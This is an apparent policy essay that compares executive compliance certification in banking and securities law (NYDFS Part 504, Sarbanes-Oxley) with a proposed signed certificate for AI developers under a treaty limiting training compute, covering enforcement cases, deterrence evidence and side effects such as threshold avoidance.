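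NYDFS's proposed *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* would have required the chief compliance officer to certify that the institution's programme met every requirement of the rule. An officer who filed an "incorrect or false" certificate could have faced criminal penalties. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2015) called the certificate the most controversial part of the proposal. The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents in-house lawyers, objected to criminal penalties for officers who certified incorrectly.

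The objection was strong. The word "incorrect" suggested that an honest mistake could be a crime, even though officers would have signed only to the best of their knowledge. One requirement was enough funding to run a compliant programme, so a compliance officer would have had to certify a budget that somebody else had set. This is one reason to have X's chief executive sign the main certificate.

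NYDFS changed most of this in its 2016 final rule. According to Mondaq's *NYS Department of Financial Services Outlines Requirements for Transaction Monitoring and Filtering*, it changed the certificate and its penalties because of serious concerns raised during the consultation.

| | 2015 proposal | 2016 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory | Chief compliance officer | Every member of the board, or one or more senior officers |
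| Standard for monitoring | Must meet a list of requirements | Must be "reasonably designed", with requirements that apply where relevant |
| Criminal penalties | Possible for an "incorrect or false" certificate | Not mentioned |
| Changes to the monitoring system | Banned if the aim is to file fewer reports, or if staff cannot review all the alerts | Allowed, but the institution must document serious weaknesses and its plans to fix them |

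The final form, as NYDFS published it, has three statements:

1. The directors or officers have reviewed the documents, reports and opinions they need.
2. They have taken "all steps necessary" to confirm that the programme complies with the rule.
3. To the best of their knowledge, it does comply.

Institutions first had to file this form by 15 April 2018. The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Annual Board Resolution or Senior Officer(s) Compliance Finding* requires them to keep the supporting records for five years.

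None of the three statements in the New York form is a claim that no money laundering took place. A bank's directors can truthfully sign the form while criminals are using the bank's accounts, if the monitoring meets the standard. The form is therefore much closer to X's statement about its inquiry than to the claim that no other run took place, which the illustrative AI certificate also contains.

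Removing the reference to criminal penalties did not clearly remove the risk. New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Penalties/Enforcement Actions* only preserves whatever powers the head of NYDFS has under other laws. The law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel (2016) warned that signatories might still face a regulatory penalty or criminal liability if the controls proved inadequate. Signatories who don't know what counts as an offence will probably pay lawyers to make the certificate as vague as possible.

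The law firm Paul Hastings points out that the rule does not apply to banks with a federal charter, so two banks in the same street can have different duties. An AI law should cover every developer above the threshold, whatever licence it holds.

### What NYDFS has done with the certificates

The table lists five cases against institutions that NYDFS regulates. The companies paid all of these penalties.

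| Company | Penalty paid to NYDFS | Role of the Part 504 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial Bank of Korea, 2020 | $35 million | NYDFS criticised it but did not charge it |
| Robinhood Crypto, 2022 | $30 million | Among the violations |
| Shinhan Bank America | $10 million | Among the violations |
| Block, 2025 | $40 million | Not charged |
| Paxos, 2025 | $26.5 million | Not charged, though the monitoring itself broke Part 504 |

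The Industrial Bank of Korea certified full compliance in April 2018 even though NYDFS had found during that year's examination that its New York branch did not comply. Levine reports in *NYDFS Issues Enforcement Action Against Industrial Bank of Korea* that the branch's compliance officer had warned management at least twice about understaffing and poor technology. The bank had plans to fix its problems, but according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2020), NYDFS did not accept that these plans justified certifying compliance. The bank also had to forfeit $51 million under an agreement with federal prosecutors.

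Robinhood Crypto's chief compliance officer wrongly certified compliance for 2019, according to White & Case's *New York State Department of Financial Services Imposes $30 Million Fine*. The officer had no staff within the company to help with anti-money-laundering work and reported to the director of product operations. Steptoe's *DFS's First Enforcement Action Against a Blockchain Company* adds that the head of anti-money-laundering at an affiliate had acknowledged that the company did not comply. The supporting statements in X's certificate are meant for this situation. If the affiliate's head of anti-money-laundering had been required to sign one, the compliance officer would have found it much harder to file a clean certificate.

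The certificate matters most in the Shinhan case. According to Orrick's *NYDFS settles with bank for compliance failures*, NYDFS charged the bank with "incorrectly certifying compliance", which does not require proof that anyone lied. Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus* explains that NYDFS's evidence was that the bank had not finished fixes it had agreed to in 2020.

These cases reveal a flaw in the form, which gives a bank nowhere to disclose a serious gap. The bank can sign a statement it doubts or miss the deadline, and the description of its planned repairs stays in its own files until an inspector asks for it. The signed notice in the illustrative AI offence would let X's officer disclose such a gap on the filing date.

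NYDFS imposed a larger penalty in July 2026, but not under Part 504. Orrick's *NYDFS fines foreign bank $50M for allegedly withholding information from investigators* (2026) describes an order against a Swedish bank and its New York branch over documents they allegedly failed to produce. NYDFS had asked for information after a 2016 leak from a Panama law firm exposed hidden financial dealings. The banks differ too much to compare the amounts closely, but a regulator evidently doesn't need a false certificate to punish a company heavily for obstructing an inquiry.

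New York's record can't show whether the threat of prison makes certificates more accurate, because NYDFS dropped the explicit threat before anyone had signed a certificate.

### The assurances from Binance

The Paxos case shows the risk of accepting a compliance officer's word. Paxos, a New York trust company, worked with Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. In 2019, Paxos asked Binance to confirm that it was keeping American customers off its unregulated platform.

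Binance's chief compliance officer, whom American Banker's *Paxos fined $48.5M over AML and Binance oversight failures* names as Samuel Lim, answered that the controls were already in effect. He later added that the platform was "completely restricting US persons". According to NYDFS's *In the Matter of Paxos Trust Company, LLC*, Paxos did not test this. Paxos also drafted a letter describing the controls for Binance to send to NYDFS.

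In October 2020, a press report alleged that Americans were getting around the restrictions with software that hides a user's location. Paxos then checked its records and found 99 US-based clients who had transferred money directly to the platform. Two Paxos employees with old Binance accounts tried to trade from New York, and both succeeded.

NYDFS ordered Paxos to stop issuing the cryptocurrency in February 2023. Paxos's 2025 settlement also requires it to spend $22 million on compliance by the end of 2027. PYMNTS's *Paxos Reaches $48.5 Million Settlement With NY Over Compliance Failings* reports that federal regulators fined Binance $4.3 billion, and that the federal government has since narrowed its enforcement against cryptocurrency companies.

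Lim gave his assurances to a business partner, so they don't show how he would have answered on a certificate that carried a criminal penalty. But a company passed a false claim to the regulator without checking it, and a government could do the same with X's figures when it reports to its treaty partners. The test that disproved the claim also took very little effort. Inspectors at X could similarly ask an engineer to launch a job above the size limit without approval. If the job started, that would cast doubt on the head of infrastructure's statement about the limit.

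### Defensive reporting

An officer who could go to prison for missing a suspicious payment, but risks nothing by reporting an innocent one, has reason to report almost everything. Critics of anti-money-laundering law call this defensive reporting, and economists have compared it to crying wolf.

Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 100 are criminal, and investigators have time to examine 1,000 reports. If the bank reports its 1,000 most suspicious payments and 60 are criminal, the investigators find all 60. If a frightened officer instead reports 50,000 payments, including 95 of the criminal ones, investigators who pick 1,000 reports at random will find only about two. They would find more if they could rank the reports themselves, but the bank usually knows its customers best.

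New York's first proposal might have made this worse. It would have banned changing a monitoring system to reduce the number of reports. According to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016), the ban would have prevented institutions from adjusting their systems in response to large numbers of false alarms. The final rule gives them some freedom to do so.

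Even without deliberate over-reporting, alerts can overwhelm a company. Block had about 18,000 unprocessed alerts in 2018 and more than 169,000 by 2020. From early 2021 to September 2022, it took an average of 129 days to turn an alert into a report. At Paxos, the team that reviewed investigations reported that some staff did not want to investigate alerts or did not have time. NYDFS attributes Block's backlog to rapid growth, poor planning and new monitoring tools that produced more alerts, so these cases are evidence about overload and not about fear of punishment.

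A delay of 129 days would be far too long under an AI agreement. X could complete a run at the ceiling in about a week, and would have filed at least one periodic certificate before anyone finished investigating the alert.

A company that can adjust its alerts can also turn off inconvenient ones. Block's system flagged some Bitcoin transfers only when the recipient's wallet had more than 1 percent exposure to wallets connected with terrorism, and blocked them automatically only when that exposure exceeded 10 percent. NYDFS found no analysis to support either threshold.

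The AI equivalent would arise mostly at cloud providers, whose officers would report mismatches between what customers said and how their chips behaved. A provider should be free to ignore a pattern that keeps producing false alarms, but it should record who made that decision and why, and investigate a random sample of the ignored cases. The authority could publish how many mismatch reports led to an inspection or a correction, which would show providers when they were reporting too much.

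### Transactions and training runs

Officers in the two fields have to examine very different amounts of activity. Money Laundering Watch's *Case Involves Familiar But Instructive Regulatory Findings* (2022) reports that Robinhood Crypto averaged 106,000 transactions a day, worth $5.3 million in total. The table compares this activity with that of X's home cluster over a quarter. The costs assume an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour.

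| | Robinhood Crypto | Developer X's home cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Events in 91 days | About 9.6 million transactions | At most 12 runs at the ceiling, or about 1,200 at the reporting threshold |
| Typical size | $50 | $1.4 million at the ceiling, $14,000 at the threshold |
| What makes an event suspect | The customer's identity, the source of the money and the pattern of payments | The amount of computation |
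| Who carries it out | Customers | The company's staff and AI agents |
| Evidence outside the company's records | Other institutions' records | Electricity use, chip deliveries and cloud bills |

No officer could examine 9.6 million transactions, and even examining them all would not reveal where every customer's money came from, so it would be unreasonable to make a bank's directors certify that none was criminal. X's officer, however, can reasonably answer for a run at the ceiling, because it would use 8 percent of the home cluster's capacity for the quarter and X can limit job size. Whether the run is lawful depends mainly on its size, provided that the treaty has settled how to measure it. This is a fairly good argument for a stricter certificate than New York's, in which the officer certifies without qualification that no violation occurred, as well as certifying the search for violations.

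The argument is weaker for training runs near the reporting threshold. A run that costs $14,000 and takes less than two hours could easily go unnoticed among a large developer's experiments, especially when agents start many of them. For runs of that size, X's position is closer to a bank's, and the certificate should rely more on controls that inspectors can test. The argument would also be weaker if an agreement banned training for a particular purpose, because an officer would have to judge what the researchers intended, much as a bank's analyst has to judge a customer.

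AI is also a harder case because an undeclared training run would be the AI developer's own work and could benefit the officer who signs the certification, whereas launderers often deceive the bank. The developer's officer therefore knows more than a bank's compliance officer does, but also has more reason to lie. A cloud provider with no stake in the developer is more like a bank.

Banking regulators can also be patient. NYDFS examined Shinhan seven times in less than ten years, and Jenner & Block count more than six years of alleged failures before the bank paid a civil penalty. Such a delay may be tolerable when the remedy is better monitoring of future payments. Under the MIRI draft, a company could train and copy a prohibited model during six years of warnings, so the authority would have to act on the first serious failure.

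Finally, NYDFS supervises many institutions, so it can see what a normal monitoring system looks like. An AI authority might supervise only a few large developers, which may be too few to show which unexplained readings are ordinary. Its early inspections should therefore include companies that nobody suspects, partly to learn what an honest developer's records look like.

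## Whether personal certification makes reports more honest

Lawmakers make false certification a crime because they expect executives who fear prison to tell the truth. New York's banking rule can't test that, but American securities law has threatened executives with prison since 2002. The argument for deterrence has four premises:

1. The officer can find out whether the certificate is true.
2. The penalty outweighs what the officer would gain by lying.
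3. Somebody is likely to discover a false certificate.
4. Prosecutors can then prove that the officer knew.

Perino (2002), in *Enron's Legislative Aftermath*, tested the Sarbanes-Oxley Act against an economic model of crime that Gary Becker published in 1968. In this model, people commit a crime if they expect to gain more from it than from obeying the law. The threat they face is roughly

expected sentence = chance of discovery × chance of conviction once discovered × length of sentence

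The expected sentence is the length of the sentence multiplied by the chances of discovery and conviction, so a long sentence adds little deterrence if either chance is small. Perino assumes a 10 percent chance that an offender is both discovered and convicted. At that rate, a ten-year maximum gives an expected sentence of at most one year, and doubling the maximum raises it to at most two.

### Testing the premises

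Officers can usually find out more than they do. *SEC Brings Another Certification Enforcement* (2004) reports that the SEC sued the chief executive of Cedric Kushner Promotions in 2004, alleging that he had signed the annual report and its certificate without reading either. In *Justifying Punishment for White-Collar Crime*, Silberfarb (2003) had expected the act's criminal provision on certificates, section 906, to end the defence of ignorance because officers would have to read what they signed. The Kushner allegations suggest that requiring a signature doesn't guarantee that they will. Developer X's certificate would do better because it includes a statement about the inquiry.

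The wording of a certificate also affects how much an officer has to find out. In a 2023 case, a federal appeals court treated certificates under section 302, the act's civil counterpart to section 906, as statements of opinion. According to BCLP's *Is it time to take a fresh look at disclosure controls* (2023), the investors lost partly because they had not adequately alleged that the officers disbelieved the certificates or had made no meaningful inquiry. This was a civil suit, so a criminal court might rule differently. But the case supports having X's officer state as fact that no other run took place, since a court could hardly call that an opinion.

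The second premise is doubtful for rich executives, at least as far as fines go. Silberfarb notes that chief executives of major American companies earned about $15.5 million on average in 2001, so the maximum fine of $5 million was about four months' pay. Congress did not index the fine to inflation, so its real value has fallen since.

Prison is a more serious threat, though the length of the sentence may matter less than lawmakers think. Perino suggests that much of the harm to an executive comes from being imprisoned at all, and that later years add less. He also points out that honesty has risks, since an executive who refuses to falsify the accounts may miss a profit forecast and lose pay or even their job. Similarly, a chief executive at X who admits to an unlawful run may lose the resulting model.

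Becker's model assumes that convicted criminals forfeit their gains. Perino doubts this for executives who can hide their money. The assumption is even less likely to hold for AI, because a court can order a company to delete a model but may not be able to find every copy.

On the third premise, Perino thinks complex white-collar crimes are probably hard to detect. He cites a review of research in which some studies found no measurable effect of harsher punishment on crime. If inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding X's hidden run, and prosecutors then have a 20 percent chance of convicting the chief executive, the combined chance is 10 percent, Perino's figure. Doubling either the sentence or the chance of conviction would raise the expected sentence by the same amount. Given the research on harsher punishment, a government would probably do better to pay for inspectors and require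 written warnings than to lengthen the sentence.

Lacey, George and Stoltenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions*, looked for lessons in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. Congress passed that law in 1977, after Lockheed and other companies had hidden foreign bribes in misleading accounts. It required companies to keep accurate books and have internal controls. Lacey and colleagues describe further bribery cases involving Lockheed in 1986–1992 and 1995. One company is limited evidence, and the law's accounting duties fell on the company instead of its chief executive. Still, the case shows that a company can offend again after a scandal and a law passed in response.

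The fourth premise is the weakest. Perino wrote in 2002 that the real difficulty in complex fraud cases had always been proving criminal intent, and that the new offences did nothing to change this. Later acquittals fit his prediction. Richard Scrushy was acquitted in 2005, and a jury acquitted two Bear Stearns fund managers in 2009. *Threat of Jail Time Has Not Yet Been Used to Give Sarbanes-Oxley Teeth* (2012), a law firm's blog post, reports that David Cardona, who had left the FBI for the SEC, told the Wall Street Journal that the 2009 verdict had made the government question its "ability to convince a jury that criminality has occurred". Cardona thought regulators, who can bring civil cases, were better placed to deal with financial wrongdoing.

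### The sworn statements of 2002

The SEC's order of 27 June 2002 gave researchers a natural experiment. It required the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies with revenue above $1.2 billion to swear that their 2001 annual report and 2002 quarterly reports were accurate, or explain under oath why they could not. The deadline was 14 August for 688 of the companies, and more than 95 percent of those met it. Those that missed it were bankrupt or in well-publicised accounting trouble.

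Researchers used an event study to test whether investors cared about certification. In an event study, researchers estimate how a company's share price normally moves with the market, use that to predict its return on the day of the event, and subtract the prediction from the actual return. The difference is called the abnormal return. If it is consistently positive on the day companies certify, investors probably learned something good.

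Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2002), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied the 688 companies with the August deadline. They found no significant abnormal returns for companies that certified or for those that failed to, and no significant change in trading volume or price volatility. They called certification a "non-event". Haslem's explanation, in a 2007 article from Florida State University, was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad".

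Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, got a different result for 40 of the companies, all of them bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks). All 40 certified, starting with two on 31 July.

| Banks | Day | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| First two to certify | 31 July | 2.2% to 2.45% |
| All that certified by 9 August | Own certification day | 0.8% to 1.0% |
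| Those that certified later | Own certification day | Not consistently different from zero |
| Those yet to certify | 31 July | 0.45% to 0.75% |
| All, leaving out three with other major news | 31 July and own day combined | 0.85% to 1.0% |
| Next 25 largest, outside the order | Same days | Not significant |

Hirtle thinks that once two banks had certified, investors expected the others to follow, so much of the gain came before most banks had signed anything. Her main result therefore depends heavily on one day, the day after President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But if the act had lifted bank shares in general, the next 25 banks should have risen too. That comparison makes her result fairly convincing, though the sample is small.

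The two studies are compatible if certification matters mainly for companies that outsiders find hard to judge. Banks are hard to judge because they hold loans whose quality is difficult to assess and assets they can sell or swap quickly. In Hirtle's sample, the gains were larger for banks with more risky loans and for banks that the credit rating agencies disagreed about. Averaging over 688 companies, most of which investors already understood, could easily hide such an effect.

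Other studies report conflicting average returns. Griffin and Lont's *Taking the Oath* (2005) found more volatility around certification but, as Hirtle reports, no significant abnormal returns. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, found positive returns on average for companies that certified by the deadline. Returns were higher for companies that were under investigation, recorded revenue aggressively or used Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. This fits the same explanation, since investors had reason to doubt these companies. Zhang and Wiersema (2009), in *Stock market reaction to CEO certification*, proposed that investors also judge a certificate by the background of the chief executive who signs it.

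These results are mildly encouraging, because a foreign government looking at X is more like an investor looking at an opaque bank than one looking at a supermarket chain. But the results measure whether people believed the reports, which could still be false. The companies had also published some of the reports before the SEC issued its order, so the oath could not have made those reports more honest. The order set no penalties of its own, though Hirtle assumes that the existing penalties for false filings applied.

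### Reporting quality before and after

One sign of dishonesty is earnings management, in which executives use accounting choices to make profits look better. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found less upward earnings management at companies that had voluntarily included a certificate. The study suggests that requiring certificates might make the remaining companies more credible. But honest executives are presumably the most willing to volunteer, so forcing the others to sign may not make them behave the same way.

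Comparing accounts from before and after 2002 doesn't show whether certification made them more honest, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made many other changes at the same time. It created a board to oversee auditors, restricted the consulting work auditors could do for companies they audited, protected whistleblowers, gave the SEC more resources and raised the penalties for several kinds of fraud. Arthur Andersen's prosecution for destroying Enron documents may also have frightened other auditors. Any of these could explain an improvement in accounts after 2002.

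Hirtle attempted a better comparison, between the 40 certifying banks and the next 25. Analysts' disagreement about each bank's future profits fell more at the certifying banks over the following year or so, which she takes as tentative evidence of a lasting effect. However, the SEC extended certification to all listed companies at the end of August 2002, so both groups were certifying during her "after" period. The difference can hardly come from only one group signing, though it could come from the attention that the original order attracted.

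India offers a cleaner comparison because its Companies Act of 2013 made executives certify annual accounts but not quarterly ones. When companies nudge profits past a round number, such as from 298 million to 301 million, too many reported profits have a zero as the second digit and too few have a nine. After the act, this pattern faded from annual profits but remained in quarterly ones, as one would expect if certification worked. But annual accounts also get a fuller audit, and stricter auditing could produce the same difference.

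### How often prosecutors have used section 906

The best available count comes from a federal task force on corporate fraud, which published the results of its first five years in 2007. It had convicted 1,236 people, including 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 finance chiefs. Plourd (2007) reports that only three of the finance chiefs were convicted of directly violating the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but does not specify whether all three violations were false certificates. The act's new securities fraud offence was involved in more than 50 cases. More than three quarters of the convictions were plea deals, so few juries had to decide what an executive knew.

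The list leaves out the finance chiefs of Enron and WorldCom, whose cases other prosecutors handled. It also includes frauds that began before section 906 became law in 2002. Even so, the prosecutors convicted dozens of finance chiefs and seem to have found the certification offence of little use.

The 2012 blog post went further and wrongly called the threat of jail "totally unused", although prosecutors had charged Scrushy under section 906. More usefully, it reported that the FBI had secured no convictions of prominent executives over the financial crisis, while the SEC had brought civil fraud cases against 81 firms and individuals.

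Prosecutors still bring the charge occasionally, usually in extreme cases. In one indictment, they alleged that the certificate was forged and that the supposed signatory wasn't acting as finance chief. An AI authority could prevent such forgeries by having officers sign in front of an official.

*Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) examined the SEC's civil enforcement of section 302 and found almost no cases against executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500. Their summary, also titled *Unflexed Muscle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), counts fewer than two dozen actions over false certificates from 2020 to 2024. The SEC filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2023 alone. In more than twenty years, it has apparently brought just one case based only on a knowingly false certificate and none based only on a careless one. In nearly all the other cases,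 it added the certificate claim to a fraud claim.

Steinberg and Steinberg argue that section 302 covers negligence, so the SEC does not need to prove that an officer lied. If proving knowledge were the only obstacle, the SEC should have brought many more of these cases. They conclude that the agency has chosen not to, particularly against executives of large companies. This matters for an AI agreement because nearly all the certifying officers would work for large companies with political influence.

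### Does signing itself make people honest?

A signature might encourage honesty by reminding people of their duty, even if nobody fears prison. In 2012 psychologists claimed that people cheat less when they sign a form before filling it in than when they sign it afterward. The claim failed to replicate in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021.

That failure concerns where people sign, so promises of honesty may still be useful. Zickfeld and colleagues later tested honesty oaths in an online tax game and found that some wordings reduced cheating while others made little difference. Careful wording might therefore help X's certificate, but I wouldn't expect much. Participants in such games have small sums at stake and answer only for themselves, whereas X's chief executive would be signing a document that lawyers had prepared, with a valuable model at stake and colleagues who wanted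 to keep it.

### Deterrence or symbolism

Prosecutions under section 906 may be rare because few executives dare to sign false certificates. Or the law may be symbolic, and Congress may have passed it to look tough in an election year, as Perino suspected.

I doubt that deterrence explains most of it. The SEC keeps bringing fraud cases that include a charge of false certification, so some executives evidently still sign false certificates. Section 906 also could add little deterrence because, as Perino notes, the general law on false statements already covered knowingly false certificates.

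A symbolic law can still do some good. Silberfarb argues that criminal statutes can change corporate culture over time by showing that society condemns an act, although he admits that this may never happen. Such a law would do this poorly if executives noticed that nobody was ever punished. Certification may also help in ways that court records don't show, for example if a finance chief asks harder questions before signing.

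Counting prosecutions can't settle the matter, because both readings predict few of them. Other data would help more:

- Random checks. If inspectors choose certificates without any prior suspicion and find few false ones, either the law deters lying or officers are honest anyway. If they find many, the law is symbolic.
- Comparisons at a threshold. If companies just above a size limit must certify and those just below need not, a difference in honesty between them is probably due to certification.
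- Changes in enforcement. If deterrence works, false certificates should become more common when officers learn that prosecutors have stopped bringing cases.
- Refusals and corrections. If officers increasingly decline to sign or correct figures beforehand, the duty is affecting their behaviour even without trials.

The first of these can't show whether executives were deterred from lying or would have been honest anyway, so it has to be combined with one of the others. Regulators enforcing an AI agreement could collect most of this information from the start by inspecting some companies at random and publishing the number of refusals and corrections. Finance regulators would have found it much harder to add such checks once the rule applied to every listed company.

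However, inspectors would have few certificates to examine. If fifteen developers each filed four a year, there would be 60. If 1 in 50 were false and inspectors caught every false one, they would still find none in about three years out of ten. A single false certificate could conceal a run above the ceiling, so finding none in a given year would be weak reassurance.

### How far finance resembles AI

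The record of section 906 probably understates how useful a false-certificate offence would be for AI. Prosecutors in finance can usually charge fraud against investors instead, but in many countries the certificate could be the main basis for a charge over an undeclared training run. It should also be easier to show that a statement about compute is false, at least when the run is far from a threshold, because experts are less likely to disagree about whether 4,000 chips ran for eight days than about whether accounts "fairly present" a company's condition.

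In other respects, certification would be harder to enforce for AI than for company accounts. Listed companies publish their accounts, so investors, journalists and rivals can look for errors, while X's certificate would go only to governments. Prosecutors might also be more reluctant to charge X's chief executive than a bank's, if their government backs X. Proving what the chief executive knew would be as hard as it is in accounting cases.

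If I were advising a treaty partner, I would treat a signed certificate as somewhat more credible than an unsigned declaration, mainly because the officer had to make an inquiry and inspectors could test specific claims. I would give the threat of prison little weight until the signatory's home country had prosecuted somebody, or had at least carried out random inspections to check for false statements.

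## Side effects on developers and on where training is done

A small chance of prison may not deter an executive who is determined to lie, but it could frighten honest executives into refusing jobs that require them to sign the certification, cancelling lawful research or moving their training abroad.

The certificate causes a side effect only if the effect would not also occur under an agreement with unsigned declarations. A developer that moves abroad to escape the ceiling on training, for example, would leave whether or not anyone had to sign. This distinction matters because most of the evidence comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which did much more than require certificates. Companies complained most about section 404, its rules on internal financial controls, so studies of the whole act probably overstate the effect of a signature.

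### Who will take the job

In 2016 the law firm DLA Piper surveyed in-house lawyers and chief compliance officers after American officials promised to pursue more individuals over corporate misconduct. *Survey Finds Potential Personal Liability Impacting Compliance Profession* (Robertson, 2016) reports that 81 percent were concerned about their personal liability and 65 percent might hesitate to stay in their post or take a similar one. Security Magazine describes the second result more mildly, reporting that the officials' statements gave people "pause" about such jobs.

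Compliance staff do not seem to be leaving the profession in large numbers. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Compliance Officer Working Conditions, Stress & Mental Health* (2025) surveyed more than 300 people who work in compliance. Personal liability was among their main sources of stress, and 20 percent were actively looking for another compliance job, but most were satisfied at work. Nearly a third had more than 15 years' experience, up from 24 percent in the 2022 edition. The survey could not reach people who had already left the profession.

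Pay is better evidence, because it shows what companies had to offer. *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Linck, Netter and Yang, 2008) found that median pay per director rose by more than $38,000, or over 50 percent, from 2001 to 2004, while chief executives' pay rose by 24 percent. More directors also left, especially from audit committees. But directors had more work as well as more risk, and new rules made companies recruit more independent directors, so fear of liability explains only part of the rise in pay. Directors also did not have to sign the certificates.

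Developer X could easily afford to pay the officers who certify its compliance 50 percent more, but a highly paid officer has more to lose by refusing to sign. To reduce that loss, X could guarantee a year's pay to any officer who loses the job after refusing in good faith.

The kind of person who takes the post may change too. Linck and colleagues found that after 2002 boards had more lawyers, financial experts and retired executives, and fewer serving executives. If engineers avoid signing and lawyers replace them, X's supporting statements will come from people who know less about the chips. This is a reason to keep each engineer's statement narrow.

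Companies usually buy insurance for their directors and officers, which can pay legal costs and damages. In a small sample, median premiums rose by more than 150 percent from 2001 to 2004. Officers must serve any prison sentence themselves, but a fine loses most of its deterrent effect if an insurer or employer pays it. The implementing law should forbid such payments, along with any promise to compensate an officer for time in prison. It should still let X pay for an officer's legal defence, provided the officer repays the money if convicted, because few honest people would take the job otherwise. An insurer that may have to pay for a long trial also has a reason to examine X's controls before setting the premium.

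Supporters of personal liability can fairly reply that some reluctance is useful. An executive who will vouch for the figures only after seeing better logs is doing what the law is meant to encourage. Critics worry that careful people will decline the post, leaving it to careless ones. The surveys and pay figures don't show which effect is larger.

### Paperwork, research and records

Each signatory at X has a reason to demand signed statements from subordinates. If the five executives who support the chief executive each asked ten people, X would have fifty more documents a quarter, most of which nobody would read closely. Banks file too many reports defensively for a similar reason, since the sender loses nothing by filing another. Respondents to Corporate Compliance Insights named paperwork and meetings among their most challenging tasks, and wanted more time for assessing risks. An AI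 law could list the statements it requires and give officers no extra credit for collecting others.

Caution may also affect research. Suppose a researcher at X wants to fine-tune a model with 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The run would be lawful with approval, but several executives would have to vouch for it. The researcher cuts it to 9 × 10^21 FLOP, below the reporting threshold. The experiment is slightly worse, and the authority receives no report of it. X's lawyers might similarly limit every large run to 7 × 10^23 FLOP, although a 5 percent tolerance would allow a declared figure of 9.5 × 10^23. X would give up about a quarter of the computing it could lawfully use, because the officer who bears the risk gains little from a slightly larger run.

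Governments that see the ceiling as a safety limit may welcome that margin. Developers would call it a loss, with some justification, since the parties agreed on the ceiling and not on a lower one. Clear counting rules and protection for honest corrections should reduce the margin. The authority could also check the distribution of run sizes. If many runs fall just below 10^22 FLOP and few just above, researchers are probably avoiding the duty.

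It is uncertain how much caution to expect. *Regulation and Bonding* (Piotroski and Srinivasan, 2008) reports executives' complaints that Sarbanes-Oxley distracted managers and made them avoid risks for fear of personal liability. Such complaints are hard to check because the act covered all American public companies, as *Did the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Affect Corporate Risk-Taking?* (Litvak, 2007) points out. A study of those companies alone cannot rule out other reasons for a change in risk.

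Senior staff may also arrange not to be told about problems. At X, an engineer who finds unexplained chip time might phone a company lawyer instead of writing to the chief executive. One respondent told Corporate Compliance Insights that in a dispute with the legal department, "Legal wins by default." The illustrative offence covers deliberate ignorance, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the chief executive suspected something. It would be safer for the software that assigns jobs to send every large alert to the chief executive and the compliance officer simultaneously and record its delivery.

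Supporters hope that liability will improve records and give safety staff more power. The evidence suggests that general threats do little to achieve either. In DLA Piper's survey, 79 percent of respondents said their company had not changed its compliance programme in response to officials' recent statements or actions, though several later explained that the programme was already strong. Only about a third were confident they had the resources they needed. In a Corporate Compliance Insights survey nine years later, 27 percent of respondents called their programme adequately resourced.

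Specific duties seem to work better. Audit committees met more than twice as often after Sarbanes-Oxley, which gave them new tasks. For X, the equivalents are the inquiry that the certificate requires and the compliance officer's power to halt a run for 72 hours. Better records might also save money. At $2 per chip-hour, X's home cluster provides about $70 million of computing a year, so if the records revealed that 1 percent of it was idle, putting that capacity to use would be worth about $700,000 a year.

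### Small developers

Much of the work behind a certificate costs roughly the same whatever the company's size. In 2004, small companies in the study by Linck and colleagues paid $3.19 in directors' fees for every $1,000 of sales, compared with $0.32 at large ones. Since 2001, the figure had risen by $0.84 at small companies and by $0.07 at large ones.

If an AI certificate took 500 hours a quarter at $200 an hour, it would cost $400,000 a year. That is about 0.6 percent of the value of X's home computing, but 36 percent for a start-up with 64 H100s, whose computing is worth $1.1 million a year. The start-up would need fewer hours than X, but probably not sixty times fewer, so its cost would still be larger relative to its computing.

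Exempting small developers would be a risky remedy under limits as low as those in the MIRI draft. At 40 percent utilisation, 64 chips would take 15 months to reach the ceiling on training runs, but only 46 days to reach the limit on post-training. An exemption based on revenue or staff would be worse, because a company with no revenue or staff can still rent chips.

Companies also restructure to qualify for exemptions. American companies could generally stop reporting to the SEC only if they had fewer than 300 registered shareholders. *Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) identified 68 companies that used transactions such as share consolidations to get below that number while their shares continued to trade. A developer could similarly divide its chips among several companies to qualify for an exemption.

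Small developers should get a simpler duty instead of an exemption. A company with fewer than 100 chips could file one short certificate a year, using free software that produces the logs. It should still report any run above 10^22 FLOP before starting, and a knowingly false certificate should carry the same penalty as for larger developers. Inspectors would wait longer for the company's report on its past activity, but this is acceptable if cloud providers report every quarter on the chips it rents.

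### Companies that left American markets

After 2002, critics warned that Sarbanes-Oxley would drive companies away, and many did leave. Leuz and colleagues counted 484 American companies that "went dark" from 1998 to 2004, meaning they stopped reporting to the SEC while their shares still traded. About 300 did so in 2003 and 2004. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does Sarbanes-Oxley Hurt Shareholders and Hide Poor Management?* gives 198 for 2003, up from 67 the year before. After adjusting for share prices, new listings and the existing trend, Leuz and colleagues attribute about ten extra departures a month to the act.

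The companies usually said they were leaving to save money, and many were small and in financial trouble. But their share prices fell by roughly 10 percent on average around the time of the decision to leave. Some investors may have taken the decision as a sign of worse trouble ahead, while others may have suspected insiders of escaping scrutiny. Leuz and colleagues found evidence for both explanations. Companies with weak boards were more likely to leave, as were companies with spare cash but few good ways to invest it. After the act, spare cash became a stronger predictor of leaving, while financial distress became a weaker one.

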